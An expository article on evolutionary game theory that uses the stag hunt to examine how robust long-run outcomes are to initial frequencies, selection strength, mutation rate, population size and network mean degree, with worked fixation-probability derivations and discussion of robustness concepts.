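# Robustness of evolutionary game outcomes to initial frequencies, selection strength, mutation rate, population size and mean degree

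## Evolutionary games in finite populations: the model and its five parameters

Evolutionary game theory uses mathematics to study how strategies, or fixed rules of behaviour, spread through a population. Each individual receives a payoff that depends on its own strategy and on the strategies of those it meets. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, either because the individuals using them leave more offspring or because others imitate them. Biologists apply these models to animal conflict and to competition between strains of bacteria, and social scientists apply them to cooperation and convention. Researchers usually ask which strategy most of the population will use in the long run.

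The outcome of an evolutionary game depends first on the game itself, meaning its table of payoffs, and then on settings that the modeller has to choose, often with little evidence. Five of these settings recur: the initial frequencies of the strategies, selection strength (how strongly payoffs influence copying), mutation rate (how often individuals change strategy at random), population size, and mean degree (the average number of neighbours per individual). A prediction that holds under any reasonable change in these settings is much more useful than one that holds for only a single combination.

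The field goes back to Maynard Smith and Price (1973), who used game theory and computer simulation in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* to explain why fights between animals of the same species seldom end in serious injury. They concluded that restraint benefits the individual animal as well as the species. Taylor and Jonker added an equation of motion for very large populations in 1978. In 1990 Foster and Young's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* added random shocks to the theory and showed that long-run stability under such shocks differs from the older notion of an evolutionarily stable strategy. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, worked out what selection favours when the population is finite and chance matters at every step. The model below follows this work on finite populations.

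### Payoffs and the replicator equation

In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose between stag, which they catch only if both hunt it, and hare, which either can catch alone. Strategy A hunts stag and strategy B hunts hare. The table shows what the individual on the left earns from one encounter.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A earns** | 10 | 0 |
| **B earns** | 6 | 3 |

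General formulas use the letters a, b, c and d for the four entries, read row by row, so here a = 10, b = 0, c = 6 and d = 3. The best choice is to do what the partner does, which makes this a coordination game. Everyone earns 10 if all hunt stag, but only 3 if all hunt hare. Hare is still the safer choice, because a hare hunter always earns at least 3, while a lone stag hunter earns nothing. The risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns more against an even mixture of both. Here it is A, which earns 5 against B's 4.5. This narrow margin is useful because small changes elsewhere in the model can then affect the result.

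The simplest dynamics assume a population so large that chance averages out. Let x be the share of A in such a population, and let everyone be equally likely to meet everyone else. An A individual earns 10x on average and a B individual earns 6x + 3(1 − x), or 3 + 3x. The replicator equation, the one due to Taylor and Jonker, makes the growth rate of a strategy equal to its payoff minus the population average. For two strategies it takes the form

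dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff of A − payoff of B),

and for the stag hunt

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(7x − 3).

The population stops changing where the right-hand side is zero, which happens at x = 0, x = 3/7 and x = 1. At 3/7, about 43% stag hunters, both strategies earn the same. This equilibrium is unstable, because with slightly more stag hunters A earns more and spreads until everyone plays it, and with slightly fewer B earns more and takes over. The two stable equilibria are therefore the uniform populations. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the dynamics lead to it. The basin of all-A runs from 3/7 to 1. It is the larger basin because A is risk-dominant, and in any two-strategy coordination game the risk-dominant strategy has the larger basin.

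Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish four cases for two strategies, depending on the payoffs. One strategy may dominate, meaning that it earns more in every mixture, and it then takes over from any mixed start. Each strategy may instead do better when it is common, as in the stag hunt. If each does better when it is rare, the population settles at a stable mixture. If the two always earn the same, every mixture is an equilibrium.

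The replicator equation is deterministic, and a strategy with zero share stays at zero. In a finite population, chance affects each strategy's share, and mutation can introduce strategies that are absent.

### One step of the finite process

Suppose now that the population has N individuals, of whom j play A and N − j play B. Everyone plays everyone else and receives the average payoff from these N − 1 encounters. Nobody plays against themselves, so an A individual meets j − 1 others of its own kind. For the stag hunt the average payoffs are

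payoff of A = 10(j − 1)/(N − 1),

payoff of B = (6j + 3(N − j − 1))/(N − 1),

and the payoff advantage of A, written Δ(j), is their difference:

Δ(j) = (7j − 3N − 7)/(N − 1).

It changes sign at j = 3N/7 + 1, one individual above the number given by the replicator equation's threshold frequency of 3/7, because individuals cannot play against themselves.

Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, set out the time step that serves as the standard here:

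1. Pick one individual at random, the focal individual.
2. With probability μ, the mutation rate, the focal individual ignores payoffs and adopts A or B with equal chance. The step then ends.
3. Otherwise, pick a second individual at random, the role model, and compare the two payoffs.
4. The focal individual copies the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff advantage of the role model)), and otherwise keeps its own.

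The formula in the fourth line is the pairwise comparison rule, and β is the selection strength. At β = 0 the exponential equals 1, so the probability of copying is one half regardless of payoffs. As β grows, the focal individual becomes more likely to copy a role model with a higher payoff and less likely to copy one with a lower payoff. At very large β, only the order of the payoffs matters. At any finite β, the focal individual sometimes copies a strategy with a lower payoff, so a finite population can change in ways that are impossible under the replicator equation.

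With N = 20 and five stag hunters, a stag hunter earns 40/19, about 2.1, and a hare hunter earns about 3.8. If β = 0.1, a hare hunter who compares itself with a stag hunter switches with probability 0.46, and a stag hunter who compares itself with a hare hunter switches with probability 0.54. Selection therefore favours hare hunting only weakly, and chance can easily outweigh it.

Values of β can't be compared directly between papers that calculate payoffs differently. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) uses the same rule but adds up the payoffs from all encounters instead of averaging them, which makes payoff differences N − 1 times as large. In a population of 20, a β of 0.1 with summed payoffs is equivalent to a β of 1.9 with averaged payoffs.

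Because only the focal individual can change, j moves by at most one per step. The probabilities of a step up and a step down are

T⁺(j) = (1 − μ) × (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ(j))) + (μ/2) × (N − j)/N,

T⁻(j) = (1 − μ) × (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(βΔ(j))) + (μ/2) × j/N.

In each line, the first term covers copying, which needs one individual of each kind, and the second covers mutation. These two formulas fully define the model for a population in which everyone meets everyone.

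Without mutation, the average change in j per step is T⁺(j) − T⁻(j) = (j/N)((N − j)/N) tanh(βΔ(j)/2). Since tanh has the same sign as its argument, the population moves on average towards whichever strategy earns more, as in the replicator equation, and for small β it does so in proportion to the payoff difference. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco give the size of the noise around this average as √(x(1 − x)/N), with N steps as the unit of time. Near an even split, this is 5 percentage points for 100 individuals and half a point for 10,000. If β is small, the process approaches the replicator equation as N goes to infinity, apart from a difference in speed.

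The main alternative to pairwise comparison is the Moran process, which comes from population genetics. At each step, one individual is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. Fitness is an increasing function of payoff. If fitness is exp(β × payoff), the ratio of downward to upward steps is the same as under pairwise comparison, and so are all the results below that depend on that ratio. A linear fitness function also gives the same results under weak selection, where β is so small that only its first-order effect matters.

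With strong selection, a linear function from payoff to fitness can give quite different results for the same payoff table. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, set fitness equal to payoff before they introduce weak selection. If fitness equals payoff in the stag hunt, a lone stag hunter among hare hunters has fitness zero. It never reproduces, so stag hunting cannot spread from a single mutant in a population of any size.

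### Why one strategy takes over when nobody mutates

When μ is zero, a population in which everyone plays A stays that way because there is no B to copy. The same is true of all-B, and both states are called absorbing. Every mixed state is temporary, because from any mixture there is some chance that the next steps all go in the same direction until one strategy has vanished. A finite population has finitely many mixtures, so there is a smallest such chance, p. The probability that the population is still mixed after m stretches of N steps is then at most (1 − p)^m, which goes to zero as m grows. One strategy is therefore certain to take over, which is called fixation.

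Fixation is certain, but it can take a long time. Traulsen and Hauert point out that in games where each strategy does better when rare, the average time to fixation grows exponentially with the population size, so for practical purposes the mixture that the replicator equation predicts persists. This delay is less of a problem in the stag hunt, because selection pushes the population away from intermediate frequencies.

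Which strategy wins depends on chance. The standard measure is the fixation probability, the probability that a single mutant's strategy takes over the whole population. ρ_A is the fixation probability of a single A among N − 1 B's, and ρ_B is that of a single B among N − 1 A's. The derivation follows in full because everything later depends on it.

Let φ(j) be the probability that A takes over when j individuals play it. Clearly φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. After one step from j the population is at j + 1, at j − 1 or still at j, so

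φ(j) = T⁺(j)φ(j + 1) + T⁻(j)φ(j − 1) + (1 − T⁺(j) − T⁻(j))φ(j).

Write γ(j) for the ratio T⁻(j)/T⁺(j). Moving terms around gives

φ(j + 1) − φ(j) = γ(j) × (φ(j) − φ(j − 1)).

In words, each additional A raises the chance of takeover by γ(j) times as much as the one before did. The first of these increments is φ(1), which is ρ_A. The second is ρ_A × γ(1), the third ρ_A × γ(1)γ(2), and so on. All N of them together must add up to 1, because φ climbs from 0 to 1. Hence

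ρ_A = 1/(1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N − 1)).

The last increment is 1 − φ(N − 1), the chance that A fails to take over when all but one individual already play it. But that is the chance that the single B wins. So

ρ_B = ρ_A × γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N − 1).

If payoffs have no influence, every γ is 1 and a single mutant takes over with probability 1/N. In the stag hunt with N = 20 and β = 0.1, the formulas give ρ_A = 0.018 and ρ_B = 0.013. Both are well below the neutral value of 0.05, as expected in a coordination game, but A invades somewhat more easily than B. The same increments also give the chance of takeover from larger starting groups, which is 17% from five stag hunters, 53% from ten and 87% from fifteen.

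### Mutation and the stationary distribution

With mutation there are no absorbing states. A population made up entirely of hare hunters will eventually produce a stag hunter, and from there it can reach any mixture of the two. Since the process never settles permanently in one state, we describe its long-run behaviour by the stationary distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state.

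A standard theorem on random processes with finitely many states (Markov chains) guarantees that there is exactly one such distribution whenever the process can get from every state to every other. Mutation secures this condition, however small μ is, so long as it is not zero. For the present model it is even possible to write the distribution down. Since j changes by at most one, the population must in the long run cross from j to j + 1 as often as it crosses back. If p(j) is the share of time with j individuals playing A, then

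p(j) × T⁺(j) = p(j + 1) × T⁻(j + 1).

Starting from p(0), this gives each p(j) in turn, and the requirement that they sum to 1 fixes p(0). Neither step uses the initial state. In *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019) compare ways to compute quantities like p(j) for the Moran process and show that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to N.

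The formula is exact but not easy to interpret, and with more than two strategies the corresponding calculation soon becomes laborious. Much of the literature therefore relies on the rare-mutation limit, which assumes that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population is uniform nearly all the time. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that one can then ignore the mixed states and treat the process as a series of jumps between uniform populations, where the probability of a jump is the probability that the mutant arises times its fixation probability. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”*, gave another proof that covers a wider class of processes.

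With two strategies the result takes one line. An all-B population produces an A mutant with probability μ/2 per step, and the mutant succeeds with probability ρ_A. An all-A population produces a B mutant equally often, and that one succeeds with probability ρ_B. Jumps in the two directions must balance, so the time in all-A stands to the time in all-B as ρ_A stands to ρ_B, and

long-run share of A = ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B).

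The mutation rate cancels only because mutation is symmetric. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, give the version for unequal rates, in which each fixation probability is multiplied by its own mutation rate. They note that sufficiently unequal rates can reverse any advantage in the game as long as selection is not infinitely strong. In the stag hunt with N = 20 and β = 0.1, A's lead disappears if stag hunters mutate just 1.35 times as often as hare hunters.

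### The long-run share of stag hunters

What remains is to put the payoffs in. Under pairwise comparison without mutation, the terms for choosing the two individuals cancel from T⁻(j)/T⁺(j), and what is left of the copying probabilities simplifies to

γ(j) = exp(−βΔ(j)).

A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. The ratio of the fixation probabilities therefore depends only on the payoff advantage of A added up over all the mixed states:

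ρ_A/ρ_B = exp(β × (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(N − 1))).

For the stag hunt each term is (7j − 3N − 7)/(N − 1). The numbers from 1 to N − 1 add up to N(N − 1)/2, so the first part of the sum is 7N/2. The second part does not depend on j and occurs N − 1 times, which makes 3N + 7. The total is

7N/2 − 3N − 7 = (N − 14)/2.

It follows that

ρ_A/ρ_B = exp(β(N − 14)/2),

long-run share of A = 1/(1 + exp(−β(N − 14)/2)).

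At N = 20 and β = 0.1 the share is 57%, which agrees with the two fixation probabilities above. At N = 14 it is exactly one half for every β. Antal and colleagues give the general condition for A's share to exceed one half as a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2). With the stag hunt's payoffs, this reduces to N > 14.

Under rare mutation, a share of 57% means that the population consists entirely of stag hunters 57% of the time and entirely of hare hunters for nearly all the rest. Mixed populations, such as one in which 57% of individuals hunt stag, hardly ever occur.

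The formula also doesn't show how long it takes to reach the long-run average. Antal and colleagues warn that in coordination games with strong selection both fixation probabilities are very small, so the process may take a very long time before the share of time spent in each state resembles the stationary distribution. In the stag hunt with N = 20 and β = 1, the formula gives stag hunting 95% of the time, but ρ_A is only about 0.00000006. On average, some 16 million stag-hunting mutants would fail in a population of hare hunters before one took over. Over a realistic period, a population would therefore keep whichever strategy it started with.

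### When individuals meet only their neighbours

On a network, each individual occupies a position, or node, and is linked to certain others, its neighbours. It plays only with its neighbours and picks its role model from among them in step 3 of the process. The mean degree k is the average number of neighbours, which equals twice the number of links divided by N. The population described so far, in which everyone meets everyone, is the special case k = N − 1.

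The restriction matters because payoffs now depend on who is next to whom. Suppose the hunters stand in a ring, each with two neighbours, and the stag hunters form one unbroken block. A stag hunter at the edge of the block has one neighbour of each kind and earns 5 on average. The hare hunter just outside the block also has one neighbour of each kind and earns 4.5. These payoffs are the same whether stag hunters make up a tenth of the ring or nine tenths. In a population without structure, stag hunters would have almost no chance of spreading from a tenth, because the threshold is near 43%.

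On a network, the number of A players no longer describes the state of the population, and one must record which individuals they are. Hindersin and colleagues put the number of possible states at up to 2^N, which for twenty individuals is about a million instead of 21. Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem still applies, provided all the absorbing states are still known and a single mutation can lead out of all but at most one of them. But the fixation probabilities it uses seldom have a simple formula, so researchers have to use simulations for most networks.

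### Where the five parameters sit

| Parameter | Role in the model | Role in the stag-hunt formula |
|---|---|---|
| Initial frequencies | The value of j, or the arrangement on the network, before the first step | None: the stationary distribution is the same for every start |
| Selection strength β | Multiplies the payoff difference in the copying rule | Multiplies N − 14 |
| Mutation rate μ | Chance that the focal individual adopts a random strategy | Close to zero by assumption, then cancels |
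| Population size N | Number of individuals | Decides the sign of N − 14 |
| Mean degree k | Average number of partners to play with and copy | N − 1, because everyone meets everyone |

A study can set these five values separately, but what one value means can depend on another. A network of N individuals cannot have a mean degree above N − 1, so k = 30 is impossible in a population of 20 but gives a sparse network in one of 10,000. In the stag-hunt formula, β and N appear only in the product β(N − 14), so the same β is mild selection in a small population and overwhelming selection in a large one.

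Whether a mutation rate is low enough for the rare-mutation limit depends on N. According to *How small are small mutation rates?*, the approximation is good for games such as the stag hunt if μ is below 1/(N ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. This bound is 0.017 for twenty individuals and about 0.00014 for a thousand, so a mutation rate of 0.001 is safely rare in the first population but outside the guaranteed range in the second. For games with a stable mixture, the bound is much stricter and shrinks exponentially as N grows.

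## What it means for an outcome to be robust

Modellers call a result robust when it survives changes to the model. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, apply the word to implications of a model that remain the same "to a relevant degree" when the modeller varies it. How much change is relevant depends on the question, so a definition that others can check needs three parts: an outcome measure, meaning the quantity a study reports as its result, a tolerance, and a range of parameter values. The outcome is robust if the outcome measure stays within the tolerance of its baseline value everywhere in the range. Let F(θ) be the outcome measure at parameter values θ, θ₀ the baseline, ε the tolerance and R the range. The condition is then

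|F(θ) − F(θ₀)| < ε for every θ in R.

Some outcomes are categories, such as which strategy is most common. These have no useful intermediate values, so the outcome is robust only if F is the same throughout R.

### How each part changes the verdict

In the stag hunt with N = 20 and rare mutation, the long-run share of stag hunters is 1/(1 + exp(−3β)), where β is selection strength. This share is 51% at β = 0.01, 57% at β = 0.1 and 95% at β = 1. Stag hunters are the majority at all three values, so the ranking of the strategies is robust, but their share rises by 44 percentage points between the lowest β and the highest. The table uses β = 0.1 as the baseline.

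| Outcome measure | Tolerance | Range of β | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common strategy | No change | 0.01 to 1 | Yes |
| Share of stag hunters | 10 points | 0.01 to 0.2 | Yes |
| Share of stag hunters | 5 points | 0.01 to 0.2 | No |
| Share of stag hunters | 10 points | 0.01 to 1 | No |

Antal and colleagues prove that the same condition on payoffs and population size decides the ranking of the two strategies at every selection strength β above zero and every mutation rate μ below 1. Their argument starts from a tie, which would occur at N = 20 if the payoff for hunting stag together were 9⅔ instead of 10. The payoff advantage of stag hunting with 10 + i stag hunters would then be the opposite of its advantage with 10 − i, so gaining a stag hunter in one state would be as likely as losing one in the other. The stationary distribution would be symmetric, and each strategy would have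 an average frequency of one half whatever β and μ were. Raising the payoff to 10 makes gains more likely and losses less likely, which puts stag hunting ahead.

A ranking this robust can still be of little use. At β = 0.01, stag hunting leads by 50.7% to 49.3%, a difference nobody could detect in a real population. The ranking also depends on population size, because hare hunting leads when N is below 14.

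With three strategies, there are more ways to measure the outcome. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) covers a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide in every round whether to pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. One strategy always cooperates, one never does, and tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move. At low mutation rates, the average share of unconditional cooperators never exceeds one third. At high mutation rates, it does if the benefit is more than (4m − 1)/(m − 1) times the cost in a game of m rounds, or about 4.3 times for ten rounds. The mutation rate can therefore change whether unconditional cooperators exceed one third, but they never overtake tit-for-tat at either low or high mutation rates.

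### "Qualitatively similar" results

Many papers give no tolerance and report instead that results are qualitatively similar. Lim and Masuda (2024), in *To Be a Truster or Not to Be*, do so for a game in which players act both as investors, who may trust others with their money, and as trustees, who may honour that trust. They simulate it on a square lattice and on networks with a few highly connected hubs, for 100 combinations of two payoff parameters. They then change the five settings one at a time:

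| Setting | Baseline | Changed value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial share of players who invest and are trustworthy | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Selection strength β | 10 | 0.1 |
| Mutation rate μ | 0 | 0.01 |
| Population size N | 1,024 | 256 |
| Mean degree k | 4 | 12 |

Lim and Masuda call all the outcomes qualitatively similar to the baseline. But they observe that the range of payoffs under which trust evolves narrows as β falls to 0.1 and widens again below that, particularly on the lattice. The range also narrows as mean degree rises, especially on the networks with hubs. If the outcome measure is the size of this range, readers cannot tell from "similar" whether it changed a lot or a little.

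"Qualitatively similar" is informative when the author names the quality that stays the same, and these results support such a claim. When each additional investor adds more value than the one before, trust evolves more easily on the lattice and less easily on the networks with hubs. Lim and Masuda stress that the differences between the two kinds of network survive all the changes. This claim about the direction of an effect needs no numerical tolerance, because a reader can check whether the direction ever reverses. For the size of the range, Lim and Masuda could have counted the payoff combinations, out of 100, at which trusting and trustworthy players form a majority, and set a limit on how far the count may move.

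### Changing the numbers, the assumptions or the mathematics

So far only numbers within one model have changed. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) call an outcome's survival of such changes parameter robustness. They distinguish it from structural robustness, where the outcome survives changes in the model's assumptions, and representational robustness, where it survives changes in the model's mathematical form, for example from differential equations to a simulation of individual animals.

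Weisberg and Reisman take their example from ecology. When fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, predators became a larger share of the fish population, and their share fell again when fishing resumed. Vito Volterra explained this with two equations, one for prey and one for predators. In equilibrium, the number of prey is proportional to the death rate of the predators, and the number of predators is proportional to the growth rate of the prey. Fishing raises the death rate of predators and lowers the growth rate of prey, so it increases the prey and reduces the predators. Weisberg and Reisman argue that this Volterra Principle has all three kinds of robustness. It holds for other values of the rates, for models with crowding among the prey, and in simulations of individual animals.

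The stag hunt's ranking at N = 20 is less robust. It holds for every positive β, but not for every way of turning payoffs into reproduction. In the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, a lone stag hunter never reproduces, so the long-run share of stag hunters under rare mutation is zero.

Robustness can depend even on a convention such as whether individuals play against themselves. If they do, as in a variant that Antal and colleagues examine, the risk-dominant strategy is the more common one in a population of any size. For the stag hunt, (N − 1)/2 replaces (N − 14)/2 in the formula for the long-run share. At N = 20 and β = 0.1, the share of stag hunters rises from 57% to 72%, and the reversal at N = 14 disappears. The ranking is therefore robust over populations from 10 to 20 only when individuals also play against themselves.

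The outcome measure may also not exist once the mathematical form changes. The replicator equation has no long-run share of stag hunters that is independent of the starting frequency, because that frequency determines which strategy takes over. The nearest substitute is the size of the basin of attraction, which is 4/7, or 57%. It matches the share at N = 20 and β = 0.1 only by coincidence, since the size of the basin doesn't depend on β. Still, in both forms the risk-dominant strategy has the advantage in large populations.

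Houkes and Vaesen argue in *Robust!* that the three kinds of robustness results cannot be combined into a single robust theorem, partly because tests of parameters and tests of structure start from different families of models. It seems safest to report each kind separately. Whether any of the three makes a prediction more credible is another question.

### Evolutionary stability

An evolutionarily stable strategy resists invasion by rare mutants. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T, one of two conditions holds:

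- S earns more than T against an opponent who plays S, or
- the two earn the same against S, but S earns more than T against an opponent who plays T.

Both strategies in the stag hunt meet the first condition, because each is the best reply to itself. None of the five parameters appears in the definition, so both strategies are evolutionarily stable at any population size and selection strength. But their long-run shares depend on population size. At β = 1, the long-run share of stag hunters is 12% in a population of ten and 95% in a population of twenty.

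An outcome can also be robust without being evolutionarily stable. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat meets neither condition for evolutionary stability, because unconditional cooperators earn as much against it as it earns against itself, and as much against each other as it earns against them. Yet unconditional cooperators fail to overtake it at either low or high mutation rates.

### Stochastic stability

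A state is stochastically stable if the share of time that the population spends in it stays above zero as random noise vanishes. Foster and Young introduced the idea, and Kandori and colleagues applied it to coordination games in 1993. As Antal and colleagues describe the 1993 model, selection always moves the population towards the strategy that earns more, and mutation is the only source of noise.

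With N = 20, stag hunters earn more than hare hunters once there are at least ten of them. Ten simultaneous mutations are therefore enough to tip a population of hare hunters into hunting stag, while tipping a population of stag hunters into hunting hare takes eleven. If each mutation has a small probability ε, these events have probabilities of order ε¹⁰ and ε¹¹. As ε goes to zero, the first becomes arbitrarily many times more likely than the second, so the population spends nearly all its time hunting stag, and all-stag is the only stochastically stable state.

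The claim that a population hunts stag nearly all the time is not robust to noise in copying. Under pairwise comparison with selection strength β = 0.1, the share of stag hunters is only 57% however rare mutation becomes, and it passes 99% only when β exceeds about 1.5. At any fixed β, both uniform populations keep a positive share of the time as mutation vanishes, so both count as stochastically stable. The term is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether mutation or the noise in copying is vanishing.

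### Structural stability

Structural stability is a property of a system of differential equations and differs from structural robustness. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the pattern of trajectories intact. "Small" means that the right-hand sides and their derivatives change only slightly. The pattern is intact if a continuous map with a continuous inverse carries the old trajectories onto the new ones and preserves their direction in time.

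The replicator equation for the stag hunt has this property among equations that keep a uniform population uniform. The slope of its right-hand side is −3 at x = 0, 12/7 at x = 3/7 and −4 at x = 1. Because none of these slopes is zero, a slight change to the equation can move the threshold at x = 3/7 but can't remove it or create a second one. The final state is still not robust to initial frequencies, because a population that starts with 42% stag hunters ends with none, while one that starts with 44% ends with only stag hunters.

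A result can be robust even when the model behind it is not structurally stable. Volterra's predator-prey equations lack this stability because a small additional term can turn their endlessly repeating cycles into spirals. Yet *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) proves that fishing lowers the equilibrium ratio of predators to prey in a whole class of such equations. The result holds if the growth rate per prey animal doesn't rise as prey become more numerous, and each predator kills more when there are more prey. It can fail if the growth rate per prey animal does rise with their numbers, which is plausible in small populations.

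### Reproducibility

A simulation result is reproducible if someone who reprograms the model from its description, with the same parameter values, gets the same outcome measure apart from sampling error. Reproducing a result tests the original program and its description, but a result can be reproducible without being robust.

In Robert Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms, twenty agents can break a norm, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. Agents with high payoffs leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm became established every time. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, programmed the model again and ran it 1,000 times. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but after a million generations it had usually collapsed.

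The outcome also depended on the payoffs. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the cost of punishing non-punishers and the severity of that punishment to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the gain from breaking the norm from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. They attribute this surprising result to more frequent violations, which give agents more chances to catch those who fail to punish and so keep the willingness to punish high.

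The long-run collapse depends in turn on how agents reproduce when all payoffs are equal. Axelrod's rule makes two copies of every agent whose payoff is at least one standard deviation above the average. If nobody breaks the norm, all payoffs are equal and the standard deviation is zero, so every agent qualifies. The program then doubles the population and discards half of it at random, which can remove many of the agents willing to punish. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod’s Model*, made one copy of each agent in this case. With this change, the norm collapsed in 13% of 1,000 runs of a million generations, compared with nearly 70% in Galan and Izquierdo's version.

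Mahmoud and colleagues also varied the mutation rate, with ten runs at each value. The norm never collapsed at a rate of 0.0001, but it collapsed in about 80% of runs near 0.005. At 0.01, the rate used in the 1,000 runs, it collapsed in 13% of runs, as reported above. Someone who compared only 0.0001 with 0.01 would have found a difference of 13 percentage points, within a tolerance of 20, and missed the peak between them.

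## Initial frequencies

In the stag hunt, the starting share of stag hunters determines which strategy takes over under the replicator equation. In a finite population without mutation, it only affects each strategy's probability of taking over, and with mutation it has no effect on the long-run averages. This last result is a theorem, but it can be a poor guide to what a real population will do, because even 100 players may need longer than the age of the universe to approach their long-run average.

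### When the start decides

Initial frequencies affect the outcome of the stag hunt because the game has two stable states, whose basins of attraction meet at a frequency of 3/7. In games with a single stable state, every mixed initial population reaches that state.

In the model Torsell describes in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, selfish players and players who dislike unequal outcomes learn to divide a resource over repeated encounters. If types with higher earnings grow faster, the players who dislike inequality take over from any initial frequency above zero. One can therefore predict the outcome without estimating initial frequencies, whereas in the stag hunt an error of two percentage points in that estimate can reverse the prediction near the threshold.

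### Odds in a finite population

Without mutation, the probability that stag hunting takes over from j stag hunters is φ(j), the sum of the first j increments derived earlier. The increment from m to m + 1 is proportional to γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(m), which in the stag hunt equals

exp(−βm(7m − 6N − 7)/(2(N − 1))).

The exponent is quadratic in m, so the increments of φ(j) follow a bell curve with centre 3N/7 + ½ and standard deviation √((N − 1)/(7β)). As j grows, φ(j) therefore rises in an S-shape and passes one half close to the deterministic threshold. For 100 hunters, the standard deviation is about 12 individuals at β = 0.1 and about 4 at β = 1.

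| Stag hunters at the start, out of 100 | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 2% | 0.00000001% |
| 30 | 30% | 12% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 40% | 37% | 15% |
| 50 | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| 60 | 60% | 91% | 99.999% |

If payoffs have no influence, a strategy's chance of taking over equals its initial frequency. Selection makes this linear relationship closer to a step function.

A larger population has the same effect. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of N, so it shrinks as a share of the population. At β = 0.1, a population that starts with 40% stag hunters ends up all-stag 37% of the time with 100 hunters but only 0.8% of the time with 10,000. On a network, the odds also depend on where the stag hunters are, for instance whether they occupy the hubs.

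### Why mutation removes the influence of the start

With mutation, a population that starts with only stag hunters and one of equal size that starts with only hare hunters converge to the same stationary distribution. To show this, we can let the two evolve independently until they happen to contain the same number of stag hunters, then use the same random draws for both, so that they remain identical. Mutation gives any pair of states some chance of reaching equal numbers within a fixed number of steps, so the populations eventually match with probability 1. The probability that they still differ therefore falls to zero over time, and any difference between their distributions disappears with it.

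But the initial frequencies lose their influence only as fast as the two populations converge, and in a coordination game they can converge only if a mutant succeeds against the prevailing strategy. The table covers 100 hunters who begin by hunting hare. The conversion from steps to years assumes that each hunter reconsiders once a day on average and that the mutation rate is 0.0001.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
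|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of stag hunters | 98.7% | Almost exactly 100% |
| Chance that a single stag hunter takes over | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Average number of mutants needed | 23,000 | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Average wait for a successful one | 12,600 years | More than 10²⁹ years |

At β = 1, the long-run share of hare hunters is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, yet no population that starts out hunting hare will ever be seen to switch. Even at β = 0.1, such a population has only a 0.8% chance of switching within a century. The initial frequencies therefore almost entirely determine which strategy is most common after a hundred years. A claim that a result doesn't depend on the initial frequencies needs to state the time horizon.

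### How long a population waits

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) showed in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* that ongoing mutation in a finite population greatly reduces the set of equilibria that can persist in the long run. In coordination games like the stag hunt, the risk-dominant strategy survives. Peyton Young published a similar result for conventions in the same year.

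In these models, stag hunting prevails because a population of 100 needs only 44 simultaneous mutants to reach it but 57 to leave it. Even 44 simultaneous mutants are extremely rare. If each hare hunter tries hunting stag with probability 5% in a given round, the chance that at least 44 do so in the same round is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that over finite time horizons, history largely determines play in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Local interaction, in which players meet only a small set of neighbours, reduces this dependence on history.

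On a ring, two adjacent stag hunters are enough for stag hunting to spread, because stag has a higher payoff than hare for anyone with one neighbour of each kind. If players choose the better reply, the pair keeps hunting stag and the hare hunters on either side switch to stag, so the block grows by two per round. With the same 5% rate of experiments, such a pair appears about every five rounds in a ring of 100. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* describes new technologies spreading in the same way, gaining local footholds relatively quickly and then expanding from them.

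The ring also shortens the wait under the pairwise comparison rule, where hunters copy their neighbours instead of working out a best reply. A lone stag hunter earns 4.5 less than the neighbours. Once there are two in a block, the stag hunter at the edge earns 0.5 more than the hare hunter next to it, and this stays true until a single hare hunter remains, who earns 1 more than the neighbours. Putting these advantages into the formula for ρ_A gives the following for 100 hunters:

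| Chance that a single stag hunter takes over | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Ring | 1 in 33 | 1 in 230 |

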